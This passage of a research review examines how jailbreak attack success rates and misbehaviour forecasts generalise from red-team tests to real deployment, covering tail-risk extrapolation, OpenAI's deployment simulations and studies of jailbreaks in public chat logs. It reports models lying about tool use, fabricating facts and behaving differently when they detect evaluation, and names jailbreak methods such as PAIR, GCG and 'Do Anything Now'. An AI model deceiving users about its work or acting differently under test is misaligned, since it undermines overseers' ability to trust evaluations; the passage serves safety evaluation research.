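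### How many independent trials?

All these calculations count independent trials, and prompts in a benchmark often aren't independent. Their writers may produce dozens of variations on one template, and a system that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. For clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be worth about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean run would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. (Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the clusters directly.) Clustering thus lowers the effective sample size, as unequal weights did in the reweighting example.

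Adaptive attackers make the problem worse. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert as a single trial if each message is based on the reply to the last. A second trial must start over with a different person, or a different random seed if the attacker is a program, and carry nothing over from the first.

The choice of unit can change the result greatly. Suppose that five experts each send 100 messages and all fail. Treating the messages as 500 independent attempts gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the chance that a message succeeds. If each expert's messages count as one campaign, the bound is 45%, and it applies to the chance that a campaign succeeds.

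But a failed campaign can still be good evidence that a system is safe. Suppose a team of experts breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a system, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because the team fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, none of them successful, to provide the same evidence if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of success against an unsafe system and a 0.05% chance against an acceptable one.

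This is also why a high ASR is weak evidence by itself. Another team might break 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones. The odds that a system is unsafe then fall by a factor of only 1.5 when the team fails and rise by only about 6% when it succeeds. Nobody can tell from one system's ASR which kind of team produced it. Kaur wants evaluators to try their methods on a reference model they know is unsafe and to estimate how often the same methods break acceptable systems. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how the methods perform on them.

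That objection applies when someone uses an ASR to judge how safe a system is. A developer forecasting the number of successful attacks needs the success rate on the actual system, regardless of how many other systems the same attackers could break. The difficulty then is that the test attacks may not resemble the real ones.

### From test prompts to real traffic

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar benchmark of 400 prompts, to 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, using the words in each prompt and a neural network's representation of its meaning. By either measure, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries (0.18 or 0.19, against about 0.06). The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so using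 both doesn't make the tests representative of real traffic.

A list of harmful requests ought to look different from a sample of ordinary conversations, most of which have nothing to do with attacks, so this difference is a weaker criticism of the benchmarks than it may seem. Kaur makes the same point, and says that the benchmarks could be far from ordinary use and still close to real attack traffic, as their designers intended. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public one, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

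The paper also contains a purely logical argument that doesn't depend on these measurements. Suppose a system fails only on one kind of prompt, which is extremely rare in the test but makes up nearly all the traffic after release. The test will almost certainly find no failures, and nearly every real attack will succeed. So finding no failures on one distribution of prompts puts no upper bound on the success rate for another, unless we add an assumption that links the two. In the terms of the transport formula, overlap has failed, or come so close to failing that the test can't reveal it.

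One linking assumption is a cap on the weights. If each kind of attack succeeds equally often in both settings, and no kind is more than *w* times as common in deployment as in the test, then the real success rate is at most *w* times the rate in the test. The largest weight in the invented reweighting example was 9, for casual attackers. With a cap of 9, a clean run of 520 would put the real rate below about 5.2% instead of 0.57%. The developer has to justify the cap with knowledge about attackers, because a clean run contains no information about it.

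Measuring the prompts' overall similarity won't justify it either. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that two distributions of risk can be as close as you like by two standard distance measures and still differ by an arbitrarily large amount in the tail, among the rarest and riskiest inputs.

### Extrapolating from failed attempts

Kaur's bounds don't distinguish between failures, but a failed query may succeed when repeated, and some failed queries come much closer to succeeding than others. Jones and colleagues measure this closeness by the elicitation probability, the probability that a single answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost always look harmless in a test that samples one answer. Measuring the probability itself is informative even if no attack in the test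 succeeds.

The goal is to predict the highest elicitation probability among *n* deployment queries from a test of only *m* queries. The procedure has six steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with *p*.
3. Rank the scores. About one query in *m* should score above the highest, two in *m* above the second highest, and so on.
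4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/*n*. The score there is ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert this score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should therefore have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%, both far higher than any in the test.

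The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard forms. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, implies the straight line. Jones and colleagues have no proof that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type. They suggest a reason to expect this, by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and then test the line on data.

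The same line can also forecast the chance of at least one success across the deployment, if each query receives one answer. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be high even if no single query is likely to work.

### How good the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each question, all meant to draw out the answer. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The researchers then repeatedly split the queries into a small test set of 100 to 1,000 and a "deployment" of 10,000 to 90,000 to compare each forecast with the true maximum.

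Across all these settings, 72% of forecasts of the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth. For forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

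Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of the method's tendency to overestimate to how step 3 places the highest scores. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, extrapolating a hundredfold from ten scores overestimates the worst case for a deployment by a factor of 4.6 on average. They warn against treating this overestimate as a safety margin, since its size changes with the settings and the shape of the tail.

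In most of these experiments, "success" meant that the target produced one particular sentence containing the answer. This takes little compute to calculate, but the same information can be worded in many other ways, so the probabilities are too low to treat as rates of successful misuse. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and checked them for a key term. Forecasts for the riskiest query were then off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, though the largest deployment had just 10,000 queries. In some cases, no query in the test worked more than half the time but at least one in the deployment did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases. All of these models date from 2024, so the results are evidence about the method rather than about the risk from current systems.

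*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence. The method alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. On small open-weight models, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model. It requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside testers don't.

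The probability of a harmful answer can also depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without any jailbreak technique. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the worst of the 25 rewordings. Forecasts of the worst case still worked well when the researchers randomly split the rewordings into a test set and a deployment set. But a random split puts versions of the same requests, written by the same model, in both sets. The worst case could be very different for people who phrase their requests differently.

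### A single source of attacks

Kaur's bounds and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues both assume that attacks in the test and the deployment come from the same source. Kaur assumes that every trial has the same success probability *p*. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries have the same distribution, and they consider only attackers who don't adapt. The source can be a mixture of many kinds of attacker, as long as the mixture stays the same and the test samples from it at random.

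Jones and colleagues' data show that the tail depends on who writes the queries. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku as red-teamers, asking which would find the riskiest query on a fixed budget when each Sonnet query cost at least ten times as much. In one example, Sonnet's riskiest queries were more dangerous than Haiku's, and the danger rose faster with the number of queries. Both models attacked the same target, so the difference came from the attackers. A line fitted to Haiku's queries would have had the wrong height and slope for Sonnet's.

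If attackers of type *z* make up a share P*(z) of the queries in deployment, the tail there is

S*(ψ) = Σ_z P*(z) S_z(ψ),

where S_z(ψ) is the share of that type's queries that score above ψ. This is the transport formula applied to each level of risk instead of to the average. Far enough out, the type with the most dangerous queries accounts for nearly all of the sum, even if its share is tiny. A shift of a fraction of a percentage point in the mix can therefore change the worst case completely while the average hardly moves.

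The ten highest scores in the test may contain no trace of such a type. If a technique makes up a share ε of all attacks, the chance that a test of *m* queries misses it while a deployment of *N* queries includes it is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses a technique that works half the time, and that all the others follow the line in the invented example. A test of 1,000 queries will miss the technique about 90% of the time. When it does, the developer will forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 queries has a 1.7% chance of success, but the deployment will contain about ten queries with a 50% chance. If someone posts the technique on a forum and its share rises tenfold, the deployment will contain about a hundred such queries, and the forecast will still be 1.7%.

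Schwarzer and Niekum, who give this formula, found that the forecasts can also fail on real prompts. They used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. For all eleven open-weight models they tested, the forecast underestimated this probability for the riskiest prompt. The test and deployment prompts came from the same pool, so a change in the mix of prompts can't be the reason. Perhaps messages written by many people have a less regular tail than prompts written by one model following one set of instructions, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. An offensive first word is also a much cruder outcome than a successful attack.

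In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum changed the mix of attacks between the test and the deployment. They instructed a small model to keep a password secret and attacked it with several families of jailbreaks. When the test contained only the mildest family and the deployment contained the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They could reduce the error by retraining the model so that its tail became more regular, but this required samples of the deployment attacks.

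A developer who knew the types of attacker could measure each type's tail separately and combine them with the formula above. This would require enough queries from each type to fit a line, and each type's share in deployment. Tests with no successes also need to be broken down by attacker type. If experts carry out 1% of attacks, a random sample of 520 attacks contains about five of theirs. Five failures are consistent with an expert success rate of up to 45%, even though the bound for all attackers together is 0.57%.

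Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, take a small step towards this by making the share of attackers adjustable. They call the share η and approximate the rate of successful jailbreaks across all users as

η × the success rate among attackers.

If one user in 1,000 is an attacker and attackers succeed 5% to 25% of the time, the overall rate is between 0.005% and 0.025%. A developer who is unsure what fraction of users (η) will be attackers can calculate the rate for several values of η.

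Their technique for estimating such small rates breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, each closer to a jailbreak than the last, and multiplies the probabilities. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. This agreement doesn't validate the formula for the whole user population, because Wang and colleagues also multiplied by η to get the reference values.

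The formula also treats all attackers as one type. The main experiment used PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its prompt after each reply. For GCG-style attacks, which add an optimised string of characters to the request, the estimate was off by about 42%. Wang and colleagues cut the error to 2.9% by recalibrating the estimate on labelled examples of these attacks. So a developer can adjust η for more attackers of a familiar kind, but needs new data when attackers change their methods. Wang and colleagues describe their model as simple scaling and leave modelling user behaviour to future work.

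Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test. These would at least start from what real users send, but attackers may still change their queries in response to the new model. A sample of real conversations can also be too small to include rare behaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's forecasts from simulated deployments lose resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

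## OpenAI's simulated deployments, checked against real use

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against queries held back from the same collection. A harder check is to forecast a rate for a new model and then measure it in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* for how often OpenAI's GPT-5 series models misbehaved in ChatGPT, for instance by writing hateful content or lying about a web search. The conversations were general ChatGPT traffic rather than a sample of attacks, so these rates aren't attack success rates. But forecasting them involves the same step from test to deployment, and the forecasts can be compared with the measured rates.

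### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, starts from conversations that users had with the model already in service.

1. Draw a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
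4. Fix a grader for each known kind and run it on every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The random sample replaces the weights in the transport formula. Each kind of conversation appears in the sample about as often as it did in the previous deployment, so the developer doesn't have to define types of user or estimate their shares.

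Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4 (all in their "Thinking" versions). The graders were language models that looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved unsafe content, such as help with violent crime, and nine involved misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

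The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use this second set, which was blind to the outcomes but not strictly pre-release.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses "Challenging Prompts", a test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports its results in system cards. To turn the test's scores into rates, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the score and the real rate for the three earlier models.

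### Forecasts and outcomes

Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which a behaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 when a new model came out. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0% on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

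A list of past failures is biased against the model that produced them. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of prompts, independently of each other. On a list of the first model's failures, the first model would fail 100% of the time and the second about 1%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about a fixed set of jailbreaks. Two older models refused less often than the new one, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to break earlier models.

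The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. Any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing would change. A few of the forecasts show how the two methods differ:

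| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were excellent, and assuming no change would have been well off. For fabricated facts it was the other way round.

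Overall, the simulation didn't beat the assumption of no change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 in the registered test). The score for a forecast *p*, when graders flag *K* of *N* replies, was

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is larger the more surprising the forecast makes the outcome. In practice a few behaviours decided the result. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted heavily against the simulation, and lying about tools counted heavily for it. Against Challenging Prompts, the simulation was closer for six of nine behaviours (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues had to correct an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmatory.

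They point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It did so for only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to foresee large changes. But nobody knows before release which behaviours will change, and the no-change forecast is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because their rates changed.

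The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sixfold, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Conversations and environment

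A forecast can fail because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model works. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, once they had some. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it continues conversations from its own, and r(5.4) the real rate. Then

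r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

In the first factor on the right, only the source of the conversations changes, while the model and the simulated environment stay the same. In the second, the conversations come from the same deployment and only the environment changes. One factor can be above 1 and the other below it, so a forecast may be accurate because two errors cancel.

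A selection diagram can represent both errors, with *Z* as the conversation so far and *Y* as whether the next reply misbehaves. A change in the mix of conversations is an arrow from *S* to *Z*, and an unrealistic environment is an arrow from *S* to *Y*. There is also an arrow from the system *X* to *Z*, because users react to a new model and because the earlier replies in each conversation came from the old model.

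For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation used different software from ChatGPT to generate replies. They have since fixed this.

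The mix of conversations mattered less than one might expect. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions during a deployment make this comparison less clear. Williams and colleagues conclude that the latest conversations may be a better basis for simulations than a long history.

Reweighting can't correct for an arrow from *S* to *Y*, but a developer can measure its effect in advance on a model already in service. OpenAI did this before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that simulating the older GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave rates that were off by a median factor of 1.2. OpenAI then compared the new model's simulated rates with GPT-5.5's simulated rates, rather than its real ones, so that distortions common to both would cancel. The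 distortions won't cancel if the simulated environment affects one model more than the other. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, networks and services that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses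 and read-only access to network services.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. This is another arrow from *S* to *Y*, and it concerns the system rather than its users. If the model refuses more often when it detects signs of a test, a red team could match real attackers perfectly and still measure the wrong rate.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI gives a figure of 5.1% for simulated ones. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment. Such remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8%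 of transcripts from two groups of alignment tests. The simulation was much closer to real use than to the tests on this measure too.

The results for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring. OpenAI simulated it on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and in 9.6% of them the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so differences between models may explain some of the twelvefold gap between Astra's simulated rate and the real one. The simulation had forecast 53% fewer serious misalignment flags for Astra than for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, the reduction was 57%, so stated awareness doesn't explain Astra's lower forecast, though unstated awareness still could. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra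 and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the next version showed even more signs of evaluation awareness, and argues that GPT-6 Astra was already aware at times without saying so.

The effect on attack success rates could be smaller than these figures suggest, because real attacks may also look like tests. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users who were informally testing what the model could do. A model that treats any elaborate jailbreak as a likely test would do so in both settings. But the published rates combine all traffic, so they don't show whether this happens.

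### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't sample ChatGPT's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used for their worst-case forecasts. WildChat's users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their chats published.

WildChat's conversations were two or three years old and recorded with much weaker models, but forecasts from them were still surprisingly good. Across the three releases, they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

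Forecast accuracy varies widely between behaviours, which the averages do not show. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a similar test on five models. Forecast rates had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. The test using WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the real rate, even though the original chats could not have contained it. But for the six behaviours most closely tied to working as an agent, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so they contain little of the work that agents now do.

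Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1. Sheahan and Carroll found the biggest loss of accuracy for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to spot without knowing how sure the model was.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models scored by both methods, the ranking almost perfectly matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models with invented scenarios. This shows only that the two tests agree, because checking the other companies' models against real use would require their private logs.

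### From ordinary users to attackers

Some of the 20 behaviours do involve people asking for things they shouldn't get. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies, exactly as forecast. That rate is a product:

share of messages that ask for such help × share of those requests that succeed.

An attack success rate is only the second factor. If one message in 1,000 asks for such help, about 16% of the requests succeed, and if one in 5,000 does, about 80% succeed. The forecast would be equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't validate any attack success rate. A developer can still use the forecast to predict the number of successes by multiplying it by the expected number of replies.

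Even the 15.9 figure is a rate of flags, and at rates this low many flags may be false positives. The same grader scored the simulation and the real traffic, so its false positives would appear in both and make the forecast look accurate.

Many attackers may be missing from the data. Williams and colleagues left out traffic from the API (the interface through which programs use the model), the coding tool Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise and temporary chats, as well as conversations with attached files. They also left out everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. People who automate their attacks would naturally use the API, and people with something to hide have good reason to choose temporary chats or opt out of sharing their data. The overlap that the transport formula requires may therefore fail for the attackers who matter most.

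Replaying a conversation for one reply also distorts attacks that take several turns, because the attacker's last message was written in response to the old model. If the old model had already partly complied, the conversation shows the assistant apparently cooperating, and the new model may comply with a request it would have refused from the start. The forecast would then be too high. If the old model had refused, the attacker's next message is aimed at that refusal, and someone facing the new model might have found a better approach, so the forecast would be too low. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues gained little by simulating several turns, but those experiments covered general traffic, in which most users have no reason to search for a weakness.

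The same applies to their finding that the mix of conversations contributed an error of at most 2.5. Attackers have more reason than ordinary users to change their approach when a new system resists them, as the role-players in the earlier example did when they switched to ciphers. Replaying their old attacks would miss that change.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it mostly can't measure rare successful attacks. OpenAI describes the method as a complement to red teaming, not a replacement, and its system cards therefore report jailbreak tests separately. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the model without its production safeguards against attackers that adapt over several turns, and called the results "directional rather than definitive".

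### An attacker-only simulation

To forecast attack success, a developer would first need a sample that includes failed attacks, because a collection of past successes would repeat the bias of Challenging Prompts. The sample would also have to cover the API and the other channels that Williams and colleagues left out, and group attempts by campaign.

The developer would then have to simulate the attacker as well as the model. A program could take over after the real attacker's first message, read the new model's replies, and decide what to try next or whether to give up. It would need to run against the complete system, including its filters and account bans.

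Such a program might be much better or worse at attacking than the people it replaces. The developer can check this before release with the kind of comparison that isolated the environment error, by running the simulated attackers against the system already in service and comparing their success rate with that of real attackers in the logs. If the simulated attackers succeed twice as often, the developer knows to fix the simulation before using it on the new system. Similar rates would be encouraging, but they wouldn't prove that the program will adapt to a new safeguard as people would. Only records from after the release that identify both failed and successful attacks can settle that.

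The comparison would also have to include the simplest forecast, which is that the success rate stays the same. If attackers succeeded in 4% of campaigns against the last system, a red-team result is useful for forecasting only if it predicts the next rate more accurately than assuming 4% again. For ordinary misbehaviour, the simulation did not beat this baseline overall.

Sample size would be a problem even for OpenAI. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack and that experts carry out 1% of attacks. The 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 would then contain about 700 attacks, only seven of them by experts. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this with weights. Oversampling attacks requires a classifier that can pick them out of ordinary traffic, and it would be most likely to miss skilled attackers who disguise their requests.

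## Who jailbreaks in public conversation logs

To reweight a red team's results, a developer needs to know how skilled real attackers are, but chat logs record only what people typed. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for signs of sophistication in 2.2 million public conversations. They found that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary chats, and they argue that real attackers' sophistication has reached a limit. If they are right, an expert red team may be much better at attacking than almost anyone a released system will face, and its success rate would greatly overestimate theirs.

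### Toxic messages and toxic replies

Nearly two million of the conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, the collection that Williams and colleagues also used for forecasting. About 78,000 come from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023 and 2024. Most of the rest are from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations.

Nobody had marked which conversations were jailbreaks, so Creo and colleagues used software that scores how toxic a message is. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak if the user's side was toxic, and as a successful one if the chatbot's side was toxic too. This gave 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 unsuccessful ones. The successes are 33% of the total, which looks like an attack success rate for real attackers.

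The 33% isn't an attack success rate, because toxicity doesn't reliably identify attacks. If someone swears at a chatbot and it swears back, this definition counts that as a successful jailbreak. If someone politely asks for help making a nerve agent and gets it, the conversation probably counts as normal. Creo and colleagues chose to ignore intent because it is hard to measure in logs and the harm depends on what the model writes. But toxicity is a poor measure of that harm. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's moderation tool classed 88.5% of the toxic user messages in its collection as sexual. The 33% may mostly reflect how often chatbots of the time went along with sexual writing.

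Measured toxicity also depends on the tool. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.1% of WildChat's user messages and another tool, Detoxify, flagged 8.1%, but both flagged only 3.7%. Zhao and colleagues checked the disagreements by hand and found that most of the messages were toxic, so each tool misses many toxic messages. Creo and colleagues used OpenAI's scores for LMSYS-Chat-1M and Detoxify for most other sources, so they didn't measure toxicity the same way in every source.

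Even people who deliberately get round a refusal often have harmless reasons. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week in mid-2024. About a quarter had tried to get something the chatbot had refused to give them. They mentioned entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits, and wanting a specific piece of information about equally often. One was writing a book and needed a gory scene. Jailbreakers rated their own knowledge of chatbots more highly than other users did, but nothing significantly predicted who jailbreaks in a regression that also included traits such as age and gender.

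The logs are also old, and they include only people who chose to share their chats. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and ShareGPT encouraged people to post their "wildest" ones, so both are unlikely places to find someone planning a crime. The rate also depends on the model. In WildChat, the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023, when OpenAI updated its models, while users' messages hardly changed. The 33% is an average over systems that had quite different safeguards and are no longer current.

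### Complex text and skilled attackers

Creo and colleagues measured complexity on a sample of 103,981 conversations rather than on all 2.2 million. They used twelve measures, including the length of the text, the variety of its vocabulary, how much a compression program could shrink it, and how predictable it was to a small language model. To compare two groups, they calculated Cliff's delta,

δ = Pr(A > B) − Pr(A < B),

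where A and B are the scores of messages drawn at random from each group. It is 0 if neither group tends to score higher, and 1 if every message in the first group scores higher than every message in the second.

They treated δ values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible, and 33 of their 36 comparisons fell in that range. The largest difference was in length, with δ = 0.20. Ignoring ties, a user's message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from a normal conversation in about 60% of pairs.

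The loose definition of a jailbreak could produce this result by itself. If only a fifth of the toxic conversations are real jailbreaks, and the rest are exactly as complex as ordinary chats, the measured δ is a fifth of its value for the real jailbreaks. Real jailbreaks could then be much more complex than ordinary chats, with δ = 0.7, and the study would still report a negligible 0.14.

Even with a better definition, complex text wouldn't be a reliable sign of a skilled attacker. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreak methods against a filter. Requests that resembled normal queries tended to get through more often than those with obvious oddities, so a skilled attacker has good reason to write plainly.

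Novices, on the other hand, can paste in something elaborate. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times. The complexity of such a prompt reflects the skill of whoever wrote it, who may never have used WildChat. The success rates of the seven ranged from 15.8% for "Do Anything Now", which had the most users, to 71.2%. Two equally unskilled people could thus differ more than fourfold in success just because they had copied different prompts. (Zhao and colleagues counted a success whenever a toxicity tool flagged the reply, which favours prompts designed to produce erotica.)

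The largest differences between sources were between the two DEF CON red-teaming events (δ = −0.45 for length), rather than between hackers and the general public. Creo and colleagues take this as evidence that complexity is much the same across populations of users, but the measures could also depend more on how an event is organised than on who takes part. They read a sample of the conversations from DEF CON and ShareGPT and found that most weren't jailbreak attempts. Many were general-knowledge questions or tests of what the system could do.

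### Technique labels

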